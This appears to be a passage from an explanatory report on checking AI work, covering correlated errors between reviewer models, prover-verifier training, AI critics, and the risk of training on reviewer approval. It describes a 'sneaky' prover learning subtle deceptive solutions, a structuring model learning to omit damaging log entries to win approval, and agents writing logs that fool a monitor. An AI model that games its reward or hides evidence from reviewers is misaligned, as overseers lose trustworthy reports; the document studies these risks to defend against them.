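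Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, which was the average within families on one of their measures. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the same family but halving one model's error rate to 10% lowers it to 6.3%. If the model from the other family accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, 9.5% get past both, which is almost as many as with the original pair.

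The measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Across 15 models and five datasets, pairing models from different families reduced shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% on one measure and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% on another. Both measures were based on the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, and the models only judged fixed claims, so the result may not apply exactly to reviewing an agent's work.

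Gorbett and colleagues also give a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A reviewer can ask both models, in separate calls, whether the first customer count came before the transfer job started and whether it came after. The two claims can't both be true, so if both models accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. It can't expose errors where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

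*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to a review, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, but that was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. The benefit may therefore come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews of doubtful origin and could not verify the rest, which weakens the comparison.

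A company choosing its models should put accuracy on its own material first. If two candidates for interpreter are equally good, it is reasonable to choose the one from a different model family than the structuring model. The company can test the pair on past migrations, as it would a challenger, and count the faults that both models miss. An interpreter with the same blind spot as the structuring model will accept "cannot convert string" as a formatting problem even when the entry is in the record. A database engineer's training is very different from any model's, so she is less likely to share that blind spot, which is a good reason to keep her as the interpreter.

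### Training a model to be checkable

So far the models have been fixed, but a developer could also train one to produce work that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. In the main experiment, the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing to build. Each round had three steps:

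1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.
2. The prover practises under an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In general, the helpful role earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

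The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long, solved each problem several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. When the prover was trained with the verifier, people judged its helpful solutions about as well as the original model's. This prover solved substantially more problems than the original model, but fewer than the prover trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

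Training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check, which is encouraging because those people took no part in the training. The same process also produced a model skilled at deception. Over the rounds, its sneaky solutions contained fewer and subtler flaws, and people became worse at spotting them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Poorly chosen training settings might also explain both failures.

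Everything needed to check a mathematics solution is on the page, so a verifier can see the flaw in a wrong one. If an evidence record leaves out entry 1,088, the verifier can't see the omission by reading the record.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by training one model to find the answer and a second to turn its reasoning into something readable. This is close to having an agent do the work and a structuring model present it. They didn't test the idea, and the readable version would need to be checked for important omissions.

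### Critics that miss faults and critics that invent them

Another approach is to train a model to criticise. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people notice flaws. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic to find bugs in code. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

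Invented faults are still a problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes software maintainers overwhelmed by plausible but wrong bug reports from AI. Agarwal has other models, including some from a different family, try to disprove each report before anyone submits it. This filter contributed to several accepted security fixes, but the paper reports a list of successes without a controlled comparison.

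Critics can also be too lenient. *DeepCritic* (2025) found that first-draft critiques often repeated the reasoning of the solution they were checking and so missed its errors. Its method therefore adds a second critique that approaches each step differently or criticises the first critique. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained only on examples recognised 98.8% of right answers but only 11.4% of wrong ones. Rewarding it for accurate critiques raised the share of faulty steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, as judged by another model.

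Choosing a critic's reward is difficult. A critic rewarded for every fault it reports will learn to invent faults, and one rewarded when people agree with it may learn to report only what they already suspect. Recent methods also reward the results of a critique. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic both for judging a solution correctly and for giving feedback that leads to a better one. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains these two abilities in separate stages. It reports that 96.2% of a sample of critiques judged the answer correctly, but the sample contained only critiques that had led to a successful correction, so the figure doesn't measure how often the critic invents faults.

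A critic may not have to be stronger than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model improved by learning from a weaker model's critiques instead of its verdicts. The strong model could use its own knowledge to act on a critique, provided the critique wasn't misleading. This fits a division of oversight in which a weaker model points to evidence and a human or stronger model judges it.

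Adding a critic can also make results worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026), which studied automated searches for good machine-learning models, found that a critic did harm when its errors all pushed in one direction, though the search could tolerate random errors. It recommends comparing results with and without the critic before relying on it. A migration reviewer could run this comparison on past cases. She could also require every criticism to cite a log entry, so that she can quickly dismiss invented faults.

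### When approval becomes the reward

A company that collects thousands of review decisions will be tempted to train its structuring model on them, rewarding it for every record that reviewers accept. Suppose a migration has lost customers, and the reviewer approves it 5% of the time when the record includes entry 1,088 but 80% of the time when the record omits it. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the model will gradually learn to leave out entries like this one, even without intending to deceive anyone or understanding what they mean.

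Kirchner and colleagues observed the basic effect in a version of their experiment that rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. The prover learned to write convincing solutions that were mostly wrong, and the researchers stopped each round once fewer than 20% were right. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, and some verifiers eventually resisted the prover for an entire round. But in another pilot study with design problems, the researchers found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

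Three remedies seem reasonable, although nobody has tested them on evidence records. The simplest is to use a fixed structuring model that never learns from reviewers' decisions. The company also has to avoid selecting for approval by hand, for example by trying twenty sets of instructions and keeping the one whose records win the most approvals. Because the structuring model stays the same, an agent whose developer trains it to pass the review may learn to write logs that the model misreads.

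The company can look for both problems with held-out audits, in which experts examine a random sample of migrations in full and nobody uses the results to train or choose a model. The sample should include approved work, because a persuasive record can get a faulty migration approved. Kirchner and colleagues ran a comparable test by training new sneaky provers from scratch to attack each verifier. These provers kept beating the verifier from the main experiment until the fifth round of training, but a verifier ten times larger resisted them after the first round. An audit that repeats the same planted faults every year would miss new weaknesses of this kind.

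If the company does train the structuring model, it can reward the model when a later check, such as a full comparison of customer numbers, confirms the reviewer's verdict. The table shows the average reward for the two possible records of the faulty migration.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Entry 1,088 included | Entry 1,088 omitted |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Her verdict is right, and someone always checks | 0.95 | 0.20 |
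| Her verdict seems right, but 60% of wrongly approved losses never come to light | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| As in the previous row, but rejected migrations earn nothing because nobody investigates them | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Verified outcomes make the honest record the better strategy, even if most losses stay hidden. The exception is the last row, which may be the most common situation in practice. A company usually learns whether approved work was sound, but it seldom investigates whether rejected work really had a fault. Unless it checks at least a sample of its rejections, the reward will favour approval again.

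Tying the prover's reward more strictly to correctness doesn't necessarily improve training, either. When Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover a fixed penalty when the correctness of its answer didn't match its role, the verifier improved less steadily than with their main reward. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. A structuring model trained on a few well-documented migrations could develop a similar shortcut, such as including every entry that contains the word "convert".
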